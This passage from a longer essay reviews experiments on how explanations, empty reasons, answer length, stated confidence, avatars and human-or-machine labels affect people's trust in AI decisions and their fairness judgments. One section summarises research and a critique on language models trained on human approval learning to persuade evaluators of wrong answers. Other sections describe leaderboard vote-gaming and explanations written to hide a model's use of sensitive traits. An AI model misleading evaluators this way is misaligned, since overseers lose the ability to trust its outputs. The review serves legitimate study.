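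The last row of the table makes this result less encouraging. People who had both explanations and disclosure recognised the bias better than people who had neither, but their approvals were no more equal. Disclosure had mostly undone the harm from the explanations. One participant was not swayed by the disclosure, writing that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

The experiment had no group that judged all 20 applicants without any disclosure. Between the two halves, everyone also answered a question about whether the AI was fair across genders, which could have made them more alert. The question is unlikely to explain the whole improvement with the university model, because people without explanations answered it too and their parity hardly changed. A more important limitation is that all the models were biased, so the study cannot show whether people who saw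 the gender bar had recognised a bias against women or would have objected to any model that used gender.

Explanations also raised participants' accuracy, by about four percentage points with the gender model and two with the university model. The researchers measured accuracy against their invented data, in which women repaid less often, so a participant who copied the model's bias could become more accurate while moving further from demographic parity. The researchers intended the data to represent the results of past discrimination, so they had good reason to emphasise parity. Someone who took the repayment figures at face value could conclude from the same results that explanations helped.

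### Why people resisted one biased model and followed another

Gendered highlights made people override the AI more in the biography experiment, but a bar for gender made them agree with it more in the loan experiment. Two differences between the experiments might explain this. All the highlighted words in the biography experiment were gendered, so the explanation offered little that could justify the recommendation. The loan explanations also included the amount borrowed, the applicant's job and other plausible reasons, which people could use to defend the prediction even if they disregarded gender. Loan repayment is also harder to judge from a profile than occupation is from a biography, and people who feel unsure may rely more on the AI.

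No experiment has yet compared these reasons directly. Goyal and colleagues cite a 2023 study of bids for rental housing with results similar to theirs. In that study, explanations of a biased model led participants to make less fair decisions, even after they stopped seeing the model's advice.

*When more precision is worse* (Müller and Klausing, 2026) suggests that people can also overlook a problematic factor that has nothing to do with a protected trait. The experiment simulated an AI system that judged from images whether people trespassing on a railway were in danger. Its explanations were sets of other images to which the system had reacted similarly. If they all shared the same scenery, for example, the system had relied on the scenery. Participants rated the system higher when it relied on relevant features, such as a person's distance from the tracks. They generally did not mind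 if it also relied on the irrelevant background, and sometimes preferred this. As with the women's colleges, an explanation can show a factor accurately without helping people see why it is a problem.

### Fair factors and fair decisions

Judging a model by its factors assumes that a fair model is one that ignores protected traits, which computer scientists call *fairness through unawareness*. The experiments above show that ignoring a trait does not guarantee fairness. The university model never used gender, yet it approved two-thirds as many women as men. In the biography experiment, the model that used only job-related words made the same six stereotyped mistakes as the model that used gendered words. Participants who saw job-related words highlighted rated the model much fairer and accepted more of its mistakes.

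A model can also become fairer by using a protected trait. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for a job, and 50 of the women and 10 of the men have had a career break. Most of the women with a break took parental leave, which doesn't affect how well they work. Of the men with a break, 40% would do the job well. The figure is 60% for men without a break and for women with or without one. The company interviews anyone whose estimated chance of doing well is at least 60%.

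A model that doesn't use gender groups everyone with a career break together. Of these 60 people, 34 (57%) would do well, so the company rejects them all. A model that uses gender can distinguish the women from the men, and the company invites the women.

| Model | Suitable women invited | Suitable men invited | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores gender | 30 of 60 (50%) | 54 of 58 (93%) | 43 points |
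| Uses gender | 60 of 60 (100%) | 54 of 58 (93%) | 7 points |

The model that uses gender is much fairer by the standard of equal opportunity. But a list of its factors would include gender, and a "what if" explanation would show a man with a career break that he would have got an interview if he were a woman. He could reasonably object that the model treats him differently from a woman with an identical record, which the law may forbid. Dodge and colleagues counted the same kind of treatment as unfair when it was based on race. The standards of equal opportunity and equal treatment conflict here, and an explanation that lists factors gives evidence only about equal treatment.

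Schoeffer and colleagues cite several studies in which participants became more willing to accept sensitive inputs after learning that the inputs made a model more accurate or equalised its error rates, or that leaving them out could harm disadvantaged groups. Participants' initial objections may therefore reflect a reasonable assumption about what such inputs do, rather than a firm principle that a model must never use them.

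Explanations that cite an acceptable-looking factor can also reassure people too much. *Rejected by an AI?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 921 people in Austria imagined an unpleasant job application that ended in rejection by an AI system or a human recruiter. Some rejection letters explained that the best candidates had at least 15 years of relevant experience and had held senior management positions. For AI decisions, this explanation raised the perceived fairness of the outcome from 1.86 to 2.18 on a five-point scale, the same rating as for a human recruiter who gave no explanation. Ratings of the process and of interpersonal treatment also rose, although the interview was just as unpleasant in every version.

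Much of that increase may be justified, because experience matters for a senior job and giving a reason is courteous. But a requirement of 15 years' experience can stand in for age and may exclude women who took time out to raise children. The letter gave no information about how the requirement affected different groups. As with the German letters about public decisions, nobody received an objectionable reason, so the study cannot show whether the content of the explanation mattered.

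A company could exploit this reassurance. Schoeffer and colleagues cite research showing that developers can write explanations that hide a model's use of a sensitive trait by attributing the trait's influence to a correlated feature that looks innocent. If a company highlighted job-related words for a model that really used gendered ones, any increase in perceived fairness would clearly distort people's judgment. The biography experiment suggests that people would also challenge fewer of the model's recommendations.

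Schoeffer and colleagues suggest giving overseers direct information about how a system treats different groups. Verheyden and colleagues tested a dashboard that combines such information with a version of the "what if" explanation. One of its measures is the share of all candidates whose recommendation would change if their gender were different. A model that ignores gender would get a perfect score on this measure even if it heavily penalised career breaks. The effect of that penalty could show up in another measure, which compares how often the system recommends jobs to each group.

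## Empty explanations, fluent answers and stated confidence

A *placebic explanation* has the form of a reason but no content, much as a placebo pill has no active drug. Unlike a list of factors, which people can assess but sometimes misread, it gives them nothing to assess. For example, a company might write, "We rejected your application because it was unsuccessful." If applicants think this is fairer than a refusal with no reason, the content of the explanation can't be what persuaded them.

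### A reason to use the copying machine

*The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) tested whether people notice that a reason is empty. An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a copying machine at a New York graduate school and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard an empty, or "placebic", reason, "because I have to make copies", or a real one, "because I'm in a rush". The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and big if the experimenter had more. The table shows how many people agreed.

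| Favour | No reason | Placebic reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% (9 of 15) | 93% (14 of 15) | 94% (15 of 16) |
| Big | 24% (6 of 25) | 24% (6 of 25) | 42% (10 of 24) |

The placebic reason worked as well as the real one when the favour was small, but made no difference when it was big. For big favours, even the real reason's advantage was not statistically significant. The researchers concluded that people comply out of habit when a request comes with anything that sounds like a reason, but start to think about the reason when complying takes effort.

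In the famous result for small favours, only five more people agreed after the placebic reason than after no reason, and an exact test on those two groups alone gives p = 0.08. The original paper reports a significant difference because its test combines both groups that heard a reason. In a partial replication, *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), compliance varied with the kind of reason, so people were apparently listening to some of the content. Later researchers have often ignored these doubts. *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), a blog post, counted 1,514 citations of the original experiment and noted that recent journal articles still mentioned it without scepticism.

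### Placebic explanations in an app

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues adapted the experiment to software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). They asked 30 Germans with a background in IT to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. A nutrition app asked for her details and recommended a salad for lunch, with two alternatives.

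One group saw no explanations. A second saw placebic explanations, which give no real reason. For example, the system asked for the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". A third learned that the algorithm used the details to work out her calorie and nutritional needs, and also saw how certain the system was. Each group had 10 people.

| Number of people who | No explanation | Placebic | Real |
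|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Felt they understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

More people felt that they understood when given placebic explanations than when given real ones. However, four of the six people given real explanations felt this strongly, compared with none of the eight given placebic ones. Eiband and colleagues ran no significance tests, which was reasonable with so few participants.

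The placebic explanation of the salad also included a promise that the recommended meal would bring the best result, so it was not completely empty. The four people who chose the salad said they wanted the best possible result for the mother, so they may have been responding to that promise rather than to the empty reason attached to it. The experiment also can't show whether anyone's trust was deserved, because the app had no algorithm. The researchers had chosen the meals in advance, so even the "real" explanations described an algorithm that didn't exist.

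Uninformative explanations can also backfire. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) showed people an image classifier with explanations that either made sense to humans or did not. The explanations that did not make sense led participants to underestimate the classifier's accuracy, whatever its true accuracy was. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to guess whether songs had won the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI's prediction when it came with a plausible but unfaithful explanation than when it came with none. An empty reason may therefore help only when nothing prompts people to examine it, which is also consistent with the copying-machine experiment.

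### What chatbots know and what users think they know

Researchers can check people's judgments of whether an answer is correct against an answer key. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) did this with 301 Americans and three language models that are now several generations old. The models answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects or short trivia questions. Participants read each answer with the model's explanation and estimated the probability that it was right.

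The researchers also measured each model's own confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, which chatbot users normally don't see. They then compared calibration and discrimination. *Calibration* is how closely confidence matches accuracy. If it is perfect, answers given 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. *Discrimination*, called sensitivity in signal detection theory, is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

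When a right answer was paired with a wrong one, the models' confidence was higher for the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations were more confident in the right answer 59% to 60% of the time, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. So the models' confidence contained information about their reliability that their explanations did not convey.

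Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy, especially on the multiple-choice questions. This is partly because the researchers chose questions from across the whole range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Someone who assumed that chatbots are usually right would have been overconfident on these questions even if the assumption held in everyday use. Participants' difficulty telling right answers from wrong ones is harder to explain this way, because a general belief about chatbots doesn't affect it.

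### Longer explanations and confident wording

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues kept the answers the same and varied the explanations. Each explanation described the model as sure, somewhat sure or not sure. It was long (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), short (24 to 34 words) or only a nine-word statement of the answer and the model's confidence.

Participants were more confident in the model's answers when the explanations were long than when they were short, and least confident when there were none. The added length could not make the answers more accurate, because they were already fixed. Participants' discrimination between right and wrong answers was 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, and the data moderately favoured no difference. The researchers think participants were processing the text superficially, through the peripheral route.

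Stated confidence also had a strong effect. Participants trusted answers more when the wording expressed certainty, although the researchers had assigned this wording regardless of the model's actual confidence. Trusting the wording was reasonable, since people who say they are unsure usually are. When the researchers looked only at ratings where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, participants were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This suggests that accurate statements of confidence would help, though nobody in the experiment used a system that made them consistently.

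Recognizing a doubtful answer did not enable people to correct it. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When they disagreed, participants were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Matching the wording to the model's confidence did not improve participants' accuracy, because they knew too little about the subjects.

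A model's written reasoning may not show what drove its answer. In this experiment, for example, the model wrote each explanation after the researchers had recorded its answer, so the explanation could not have produced it. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that a model may tend to write text that supports whatever it has already said, but they did not test this.

### How style affects votes between chatbots

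Companies often compare chatbots by asking the public to vote. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a user enters a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site then ranks the models with the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each one a strength score. If two chatbots have scores *a* and *b*, the probability that the first wins a vote is

1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*a* − *b*)</sup>).

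Equal scores give each chatbot a 50% chance. The difference *a* − *b* equals the logarithm of the odds that the first chatbot wins.

Anything that wins votes raises these scores, including length and layout. LMSYS, which ran the site, therefore added style to the formula in *Does style matter?* (2024). It estimated how much length, lists, headers and bold text each helped an answer win votes, then calculated the models' scores without those advantages. To measure length, LMSYS divided the difference between the two answers' lengths by their combined length and standardised the result. An increase of one unit on this scale added 0.249 to the log-odds of winning. The corresponding figures for lists, headers and bold text were only 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019.

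Suppose chatbot A wins 60% of its votes against chatbot B, and its answers are always one unit longer but otherwise similar in style.

| | Log-odds | Share of votes for A |
|---|---|---|
| Observed result | 0.405 | 60% |
| Contribution of length | 0.249 | |
| After the correction | 0.156 | 54% |

A still ranks above B, but by a smaller margin. If A had won only 55% of the votes, the correction would have reduced its share to 49% and put B ahead. When LMSYS applied the correction to its real rankings, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

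The corrected ranking may still be wrong, because LMSYS did not assign length at random. A longer answer may win because it shows useful working, and the correction then penalises the model for being helpful. The right correction also depends on the task. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site stopped correcting its ranking of search tools for style in August 2025, after noticing that style affected those votes differently.

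Later data also show a strong association between length and votes. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer won 20% of comparisons when it was 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) shorter than its rival, and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first before Scale AI corrected for style and fourth afterwards. Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, perhaps because they took the delay as a sign of careful thought, or because slower models give better answers in ways that the correction missed.

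Tone also affects users' votes. Arena's *Sentiment Control* reports that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them. In 2026 Arena added corrections for two further biases in one type of vote, towards the answer on the left and towards models from the company whose chatbot the user had been talking to.

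Asking people to judge accuracy separately may not improve their judgments. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. When the researchers had evaluators score several qualities separately, AI evaluators' judgments improved, particularly on factual accuracy, but crowdworkers' judgments did not improve significantly. Replacing people with AI judges would not fully solve the problem either, since *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) found that AI judges also put style ahead of factual accuracy and safety.

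Developers can take advantage of voters' tastes. Willison (2025) quotes Arena as saying that Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 customised "to optimize for human preference" without making this clear enough. An experimental version of Llama 4 was among the models that lost rank when Arena corrected for sentiment and emojis. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues that private testing and unequal access to voting data let some companies fit their models to the site.

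### Training on human approval

Human preferences can also shape a model during training. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict those ratings, and the developer trains the original model to give answers that the reward model rates highly. If people tend to approve of answers that merely sound right, this process could train the model to produce such answers.

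*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with small models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had 10 minutes to test it.

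The table compares evaluators' judgments before and after training. The two rows for reading differ in the ratings used to train the reward model. For programming, the researchers rewarded programs that passed two simple tests, to imitate how human evaluators checked them.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved | Evaluators' error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general votes from Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 46.7% to 70.2% | 40.8% to 48.2% |
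| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% to 65.1% | 42.9% to 58.5% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% to 47.9% | 31.3% to 45.7% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the models' answers were barely more accurate. In the second case, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They had not become careless, since on the programming task they spent slightly longer checking the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests.

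*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, later found serious problems in the training. On the reading task, the original study's code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model was never given the passage, so it could reward a plausible argument but could not check whether the argument was true.

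Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the first row of the table with full passages and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, but had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they trained the newer model with incomplete passages, accuracy hardly improved, though it did not fall as it had in their rerun of the original training. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the models in the other two rows. On the programming task, the code had also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

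This criticism greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces misleading models. Chandna and colleagues still think the risk is real, and say that training on user feedback has caused such behaviour in commercial products. The criticism weakens the evidence about the evaluators less, because that evidence doesn't depend on how the model learned to write persuasive arguments. The evaluators had the passage and three minutes to check the arguments, but they were still often persuaded, and they approved more wrong answers from the trained model.

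### From correctness to fairness

In Henning and Langenbach's German experiment, a nearly empty reason, a reference to applicable regulations, raised fairness ratings. But the participants were reading about other people's cases. A rejected applicant has more at stake and may be harder to satisfy, like the people whom the experimenter asked for a big favour. Even applicants who read closely enough to notice that a reason is empty can't learn the missing facts from it.

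Eiband and colleagues recommend that researchers compare real explanations with placebic (empty) ones, not only with no explanation. Fairness researchers could do the same. Yurrita and colleagues, for instance, compared a detailed explanation of a loan decision with none. Adding a third group that read an equally long but empty explanation would show how much of the rise in ratings came from the explanation's content.

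The effect of length probably also extends to fairness judgments, because people who can't check a decision may take a long explanation as a sign of a careful process. These experiments did not test this. Fluent wording can make a wrong answer look correct, and a fluent explanation can likewise make a decision look fair even if the model treats groups unequally.

Honest statements of confidence are less likely to remedy unfairness than error. A hiring model may predict with well-calibrated 90% confidence that an applicant would do badly in a job, but that figure is not the probability that the hiring decision was fair. That probability depends on the standard of fairness the company chooses and on how often its decisions meet it.

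Style correction has a similar limit. LMSYS could treat length and layout as distractions from the quality of an answer, although even that was debatable. But subtracting the effect of courtesy from an overall fairness rating would remove part of what the rating should measure. The correction makes more sense for a narrow question about whether applicants were held to the same standards, but it could still only remove the influence of style. If respondents knew nothing about the other applicants, the corrected ratings would still contain no information about them.

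The same lack of information makes it risky to optimise a system for perceived fairness. The reward model in the reading experiment scored arguments without access to the passage they were about. Chandna and colleagues identified this flaw as unrealistic for training chatbots, but it is normal for people judging decisions about themselves. Rejected applicants, for example, rate the fairness of a process they cannot see. If a company used their ratings to improve its rejection letters, it could learn which letters reassured people, but not whether its model discriminated.

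## Faces, identities and the human or machine label

A company that delivers its decisions through a video avatar has to choose the avatar's face, which most applicants will see as having a particular race and sex. The face doesn't affect how the software scores an answer, so any effect it has on perceived fairness is a presentation effect. The company also has to decide whether to tell applicants that a person or a machine judged them. The effect of this label is harder to classify, because a true label is also information about the process.

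### Two theories about artificial interviewers

In the 1990s Clifford Nass and his colleagues found that people were polite to computers and applied gender stereotypes to them, even when the only social cues were a synthetic voice or an assigned role. They called their account *computers are social actors*. Nass and Youngme Moon later described these responses as "mindless", the term used in the copying-machine experiment. People know that a computer isn't a person, but social cues trigger habits they learned from dealing with people. An applicant who insists that software has no race might therefore still apply a racial stereotype to an avatar.

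*Social identity theory*, which the psychologist Henri Tajfel introduced in the 1970s, holds that people sort themselves and others into groups and tend to favour their own. Tajfel found this favouritism in experiments even when the groups were arbitrary.

Together, the theories predict that applicants will trust an avatar more, and think its decisions fairer, if it shares their race or gender. Trust and perceived fairness should be highest when it shares both and lowest when it shares neither. *Skin-Deep Bias* (Lau, Stark and colleagues, 2026) cites mixed evidence from earlier studies of AI. In one, people trusted AI agents more if the agents were human-like and belonged to their own group. In another, students who identified strongly with their age group found an AI instructor more credible if it sounded older, perhaps because they expect professors to be old.

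### A live interview and a scripted rejection

Lau and colleagues tested these predictions with 215 people in Britain, Germany and the United States, all of whom identified as Black or white and as women or men. Each had a spoken interview of about three minutes for an imaginary customer support job. A language model wrote the interviewer's replies during the conversation, and one of four photorealistic avatars spoke them. The avatars were a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman, all with the same voice settings and background. The researchers randomly assigned each participant an avatar that shared their race, their gender, both or neither.

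Participants rated their trust in the interviewer right after the interview. They then clicked a button to see the hiring decision, a recorded video in which the same avatar politely rejected them. Every participant was rejected, so outcome favourability could not differ between the groups. Finally, participants rated the fairness of the outcome and whether their identity had influenced their treatment.

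| What the avatar shared with the participant | People | Fairness of the outcome, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither race nor gender | 53 | 2.90 |
| Gender only | 57 | 2.64 |
| Race only | 54 | 2.62 |
| Both | 51 | 2.92 |

People who shared neither trait with the avatar thought the outcome as fair as people who shared both, and those who shared one trait gave the lowest fairness ratings. Social identity theory does not predict this pattern. Trust did not vary with shared traits, averaging between 5.44 and 5.53 out of 7 in all four groups.

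The results fit the theory better on suspicion of ethnic bias. Participants agreed more that their ethnicity may have influenced their treatment when the avatar was of another race (2.19 on a 5-point scale) than when it was of their own (1.82). Both averages are on the "disagree" side of the scale, so a mismatch mostly made people less sure that there had been no bias, without convincing the typical participant that there had been.

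In a press release from the Technical University of Munich, Becker (2026) wrote that applicants trusted the avatars only until they received a rejection. The experiment can't show this, because the researchers did not measure trust again after the rejection.

### How much weight the results can bear

Matching explained only about 2% of the variation in either rating. In the ratings of outcome fairness, no two groups in the table differ by as much as two standard errors. The evidence supports the overall pattern, in which people who shared one trait with the avatar gave lower ratings than everyone else taken together.

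The paper also reports 24 statistical tests of matching, covering trust, bias, fairness, the tone of participants' answers and their eye movements. Four were significant at the usual 5% level, with p-values between 0.027 and 0.038. Chance alone would produce about one. The four are therefore probably not all flukes, but any one of them could be, and none would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests.

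The researchers also measured procedural justice with seven questions, including whether the interviewer was unbiased, but the paper gives no results for it or for suspicion of gender bias. Those results would have been useful checks on the two main findings.

Lau and colleagues suggest that sharing only one trait with an avatar gives participants mixed cues, which prompt closer scrutiny. They proposed this after seeing the results, and their data allow another explanation. Participants who shared one trait with the avatar spoke slightly more positively during the interview, so they may have felt it was going well and been more surprised by the rejection. Several participants said the rejection surprised them, and one pointed out that the interviewer had praised their answers.

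The two findings also differ in that only the extra suspicion under a racial mismatch was a distortion. The researchers had written the rejection in advance, so nobody's ethnicity affected it, and an avatar's skin colour is no evidence of how software judges applicants. The suspicion was still understandable for Black participants, since Black applicants in real labour markets get fewer callbacks than equally qualified white ones. The paper does not report whether it came mainly from Black participants, white participants or both.

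The lower fairness ratings are harder to call a distortion, because participants rated whether the rejection reflected their effort and performance, and nobody had assessed either. A low rating was therefore the most accurate answer, and participants who shared one trait with the avatar were slightly more accurate. A study that based the rejection on a real assessment could show whether matching the avatar to the participant makes people better or worse at judging a rejection.

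### Why an earlier study found no effect

In *Hi. I'm Molly, Your Virtual Interviewer!*, Biswas, Jung and colleagues (2024) ran a similar interview with 218 people in Britain and the United States. They used six avatars that varied in race (Black or white) and gender (female, male or non-binary). The choice of avatar had no detectable effect on perceived fairness (p = 0.92) or on how warm, competent and socially present the interviewer seemed.

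This does not contradict the later study, because Biswas and colleagues compared avatars and did not test whether each avatar matched the participant. If everyone rated an avatar of their own race at 5.5 and an avatar of the other race at 5.2, both avatars would average 5.35 with equal numbers of Black and white participants, and the effect of matching would not show in the averages. Their study was also too small to detect subtle effects reliably. They chose the sample size to detect effects that explain about 6% of the variation, three times as much as matching explained in the later study. Their participants also did not have to react to a rejection.

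Lau and colleagues did find that, before the rejection, participants trusted the Black avatars' competence more than the white avatars' (5.64 against 5.28 out of 7) and were more willing to have another AI interview. But there was only one avatar for each combination of race and sex, so people may simply have liked those particular faces. This is less of a problem for the results on matching, because each avatar matched some participants and not others.

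The participant's own race did matter in the earlier study. Black men rated the interview's fairness at 6.09 out of 7 on average and Black women at 5.94, compared with 5.50 for white men and 5.28 for white women. Black participants may have been comparing the software with human interviewers who had treated them worse, but the researchers did not ask about this. Participants who felt more strongly that the interviewer was warm, competent and present also thought the interview was fairer. All these ratings came from one questionnaire, so it is unclear which impression came first.

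Lau and colleagues suggest that designers offer applicants a choice of avatars, including more neutral ones. Biswas and colleagues suggest adapting an interviewer's personality and conversational style to the applicant's demographic group. These changes might make interviews more comfortable, but if the scoring model marked down Black applicants, an avatar that made them less suspicious would also make the discrimination harder to discover.

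### A friendly assistant called Emily

The avatars in these interviews differed only in appearance. Ochmann, Michels and colleagues (2024) compared a human-like system with a plain one in *Perceived algorithmic fairness*. They invited 801 people in Britain to apply for a fictitious company's pool of participants in well-paid market research. The applicants believed that the company was real and that they might get the work.

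One group of applicants dealt with a plain algorithm. A second group dealt with "Emily", an algorithm with a woman's photograph that chatted, greeted them warmly, used emojis and made typing mistakes. A third group dealt with the plain algorithm and got a short explanation of the information it used. A fourth group read that an employee would assess them. The researchers accepted or rejected applicants at random, and the applicants then rated all four kinds of justice on seven-point scales.

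The table gives the effect of changing one thing for an applicant whom the plain algorithm had rejected. Figures in brackets are not significant at the 5% level. The last column combines two coefficients from the paper's regressions.

| Type of justice | Emily instead of the plain algorithm | Adding an explanation | Acceptance instead of rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal | +0.84 | (+0.24) | +1.28 |
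| Informational | +0.36 | +0.48 | +0.97 |
| Procedural | (−0.25) | (+0.21) | +1.37 |
| Distributive | (−0.07) | (+0.04) | +3.09 |

People accurately saw Emily as courteous but did not judge the procedure or the outcome to be fairer. If anything, they thought slightly worse of the procedure. A rejected applicant who judged this way could appreciate a friendly avatar without being misled by it. The result is also evidence that ratings of one kind of justice don't always affect ratings of the others.

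The rise in the informational justice rating is more troubling. Emily's chat raised it three-quarters as much as the explanation did, although the chat included almost nothing about how the algorithm reached its decision. Some of the increase may be justified, since the scale also covers how openly and promptly the decision-maker communicates. The experiment can't show which of Emily's features mattered, because the photograph, name, emojis and greetings appeared together.

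### The same predictions from an analyst or a model

Applicants in the fourth group, whom an employee had supposedly assessed, gave about the same ratings on all four scales as those who dealt with the plain algorithm. Other experiments have found that the human or machine label does affect judgments. Oostrom, Holtrop and colleagues (2024) had 172 people complete a video interview and a personality questionnaire. Those told that an algorithm had analysed their answers found this creepier and less fair than did those told that a recruiter had.

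People who prefer a human may assume that an algorithm will make more mistakes. To rule this out, Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, showed 179 American participants predictions about whether ten people would repay a loan, and after each prediction told them whether the borrower had repaid. Some participants read that a "credit analyst" had made the predictions, and others that a "statistical model" had.

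Eight of the ten borrowers, four men and four women, had repaid. In both versions, the predictor wrongly forecast that four of these eight would default. Those four were two men and two women in the unbiased version, and all women in the biased version. The experiment therefore tested the effects of both the presentation and the decisions.

Participants rated the model less fair than the analyst (by 0.33 standard deviations), less accurate (0.27) and harder to understand (0.41), though both made the same predictions and neither gave any reasons. They were also less willing to have their own bank use the model (0.53). Until the first mistake, they rated the two about equally.

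Mok and colleagues conclude that bias widened the gap. After the first mistake in the biased version, the model's fairness rating fell by 0.43 standard deviations more than the analyst's, while in the unbiased version the difference was not significant. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a significant result and a non-significant one may not differ significantly from each other. The timing is also odd, because with the borrowers in random order, the first mistake came on average at about the second borrower, when hardly anyone could have known that only women would suffer from the mistakes.

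Participants' comments after all ten cases give the conclusion some support. Of the 34 people whose comments on the model the researchers could classify, eight called it unfair or sexist. Only four of 44 said this about the analyst, and two people who had seen the biased analyst praised the predictions as fair. If this pattern holds in larger samples, a human label may make people less sensitive to bias, not just less inclined to complain about it.

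Judging the model more harshly is sometimes reasonable. The label could not change how accurate these ten predictions were, so it should not have affected ratings of accuracy. But whether a bank should employ the predictor depends on the decisions it would make in the future. A bank can talk to a biased analyst, while a biased model may repeat the same error across thousands of applications until someone corrects it. People may also object on principle to a machine deciding who gets a loan, however accurate its predictions are.

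### Whether a machine label hides discrimination or reveals it

A machine label can also make unequal results look more acceptable. *Can algorithms legitimize discrimination?* (Bonezzi and Ostinelli, 2021) found that people were less likely to see a disparity as biased if an algorithm had produced it. People assume that an algorithm applies its rules regardless of who it is judging, so they expect it to treat everyone equally. Members of stigmatised groups made the same assumption. This assumption also led people to endorse stereotypes and made them less willing to act against results that might be discriminatory.

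Trusting the algorithm can lead people to endorse a stereotype. If they think a machine is neutral and it rejects more women than men, they may conclude that the women were less qualified. Participants in the loan experiment could not explain the gap this way, because they had just learned that the women had repaid. This may be one reason why the machine label had opposite effects in the two studies.

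*Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice* (2025) describes an experiment on hiring with 716 people, some of whom read that algorithms learn from past human decisions. Reading this had no effect on their views.

There is also evidence that algorithms can make discrimination easier to see. Boston University's *Can the Bias in Algorithms Help Us See Our Own?* describes experiments by Begüm Çeliktutan, Romain Cadario and Carey Morewedge on racism, sexism and ageism. Their 2024 paper reports that participants saw more bias in decisions attributed to an algorithm trained on their choices than in decisions attributed to themselves, even when the decisions were identical. Participants were also more willing to correct the bias when they attributed it to the algorithm.

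These results compare the bias people saw in an algorithm's decisions with the bias they saw in their own, and people are reluctant to see themselves as prejudiced. Participants saw about as much bias in other people's decisions as in the algorithm's, so the machine label probably helped by letting them judge their own choices as if they were someone else's. A manager might accept that a hiring model trained on the company's past decisions is sexist before accepting that those decisions were. Morewedge also points out that a model built from many decisions can expose a pattern of bias that a single hiring decision rarely proves. That advantage comes from having more data, not from the label.

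### Adding a human to the decision

Many public bodies combine human and machine decision-making. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked 223 people about a city that uses AI to find illegal holiday rentals, a scenario modelled on a system in Amsterdam. In one version, the AI alone decided whether to send the owner a warning letter. In the other, it flagged a property, and a civil servant evaluated the result and made the decision. The researchers call this difference the decision-maker's "profile", but it concerns only whether a human took part, and participants learned nothing about the civil servant as an individual.

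Involving the civil servant raised perceived fairness by about 1.25 points on a seven-point scale. People also rated the decision-maker higher on ability, benevolence and integrity, although its benevolence score was still below zero on a scale from −3 to 3 (−0.49, compared with −1.68 for AI alone). Perceived integrity did not differ overall by whether the system applied fixed rules or calculated probabilities, or by whether it used public records or camera footage.

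Ratings of ability alone could statistically account for the whole effect on fairness, and so could ratings of integrity alone. This fits the idea that people value a human's judgment and principles more than their kindness. However, participants gave all the ratings in one sitting, so a good general impression could have raised every score.

Some of the same researchers ran the experiment about Kim's loan, in which human oversight had no detectable effect. The employee in that experiment checked only the uncertain cases, while the civil servant here made every final decision. Yurrita and colleagues think this explains the different results, although the two studies also used different settings and measures.

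Giving a human the final say changes the process itself, so the higher ratings are not simply a presentation effect. Whether those ratings are accurate depends on what the civil servant does. In the experiments on biographies and loans, people often accepted an AI system's mistakes even when they could overrule it. A city whose officials approved every flag would probably get similar ratings, because residents would read the same description of the process.

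### Why the effect of the label varies

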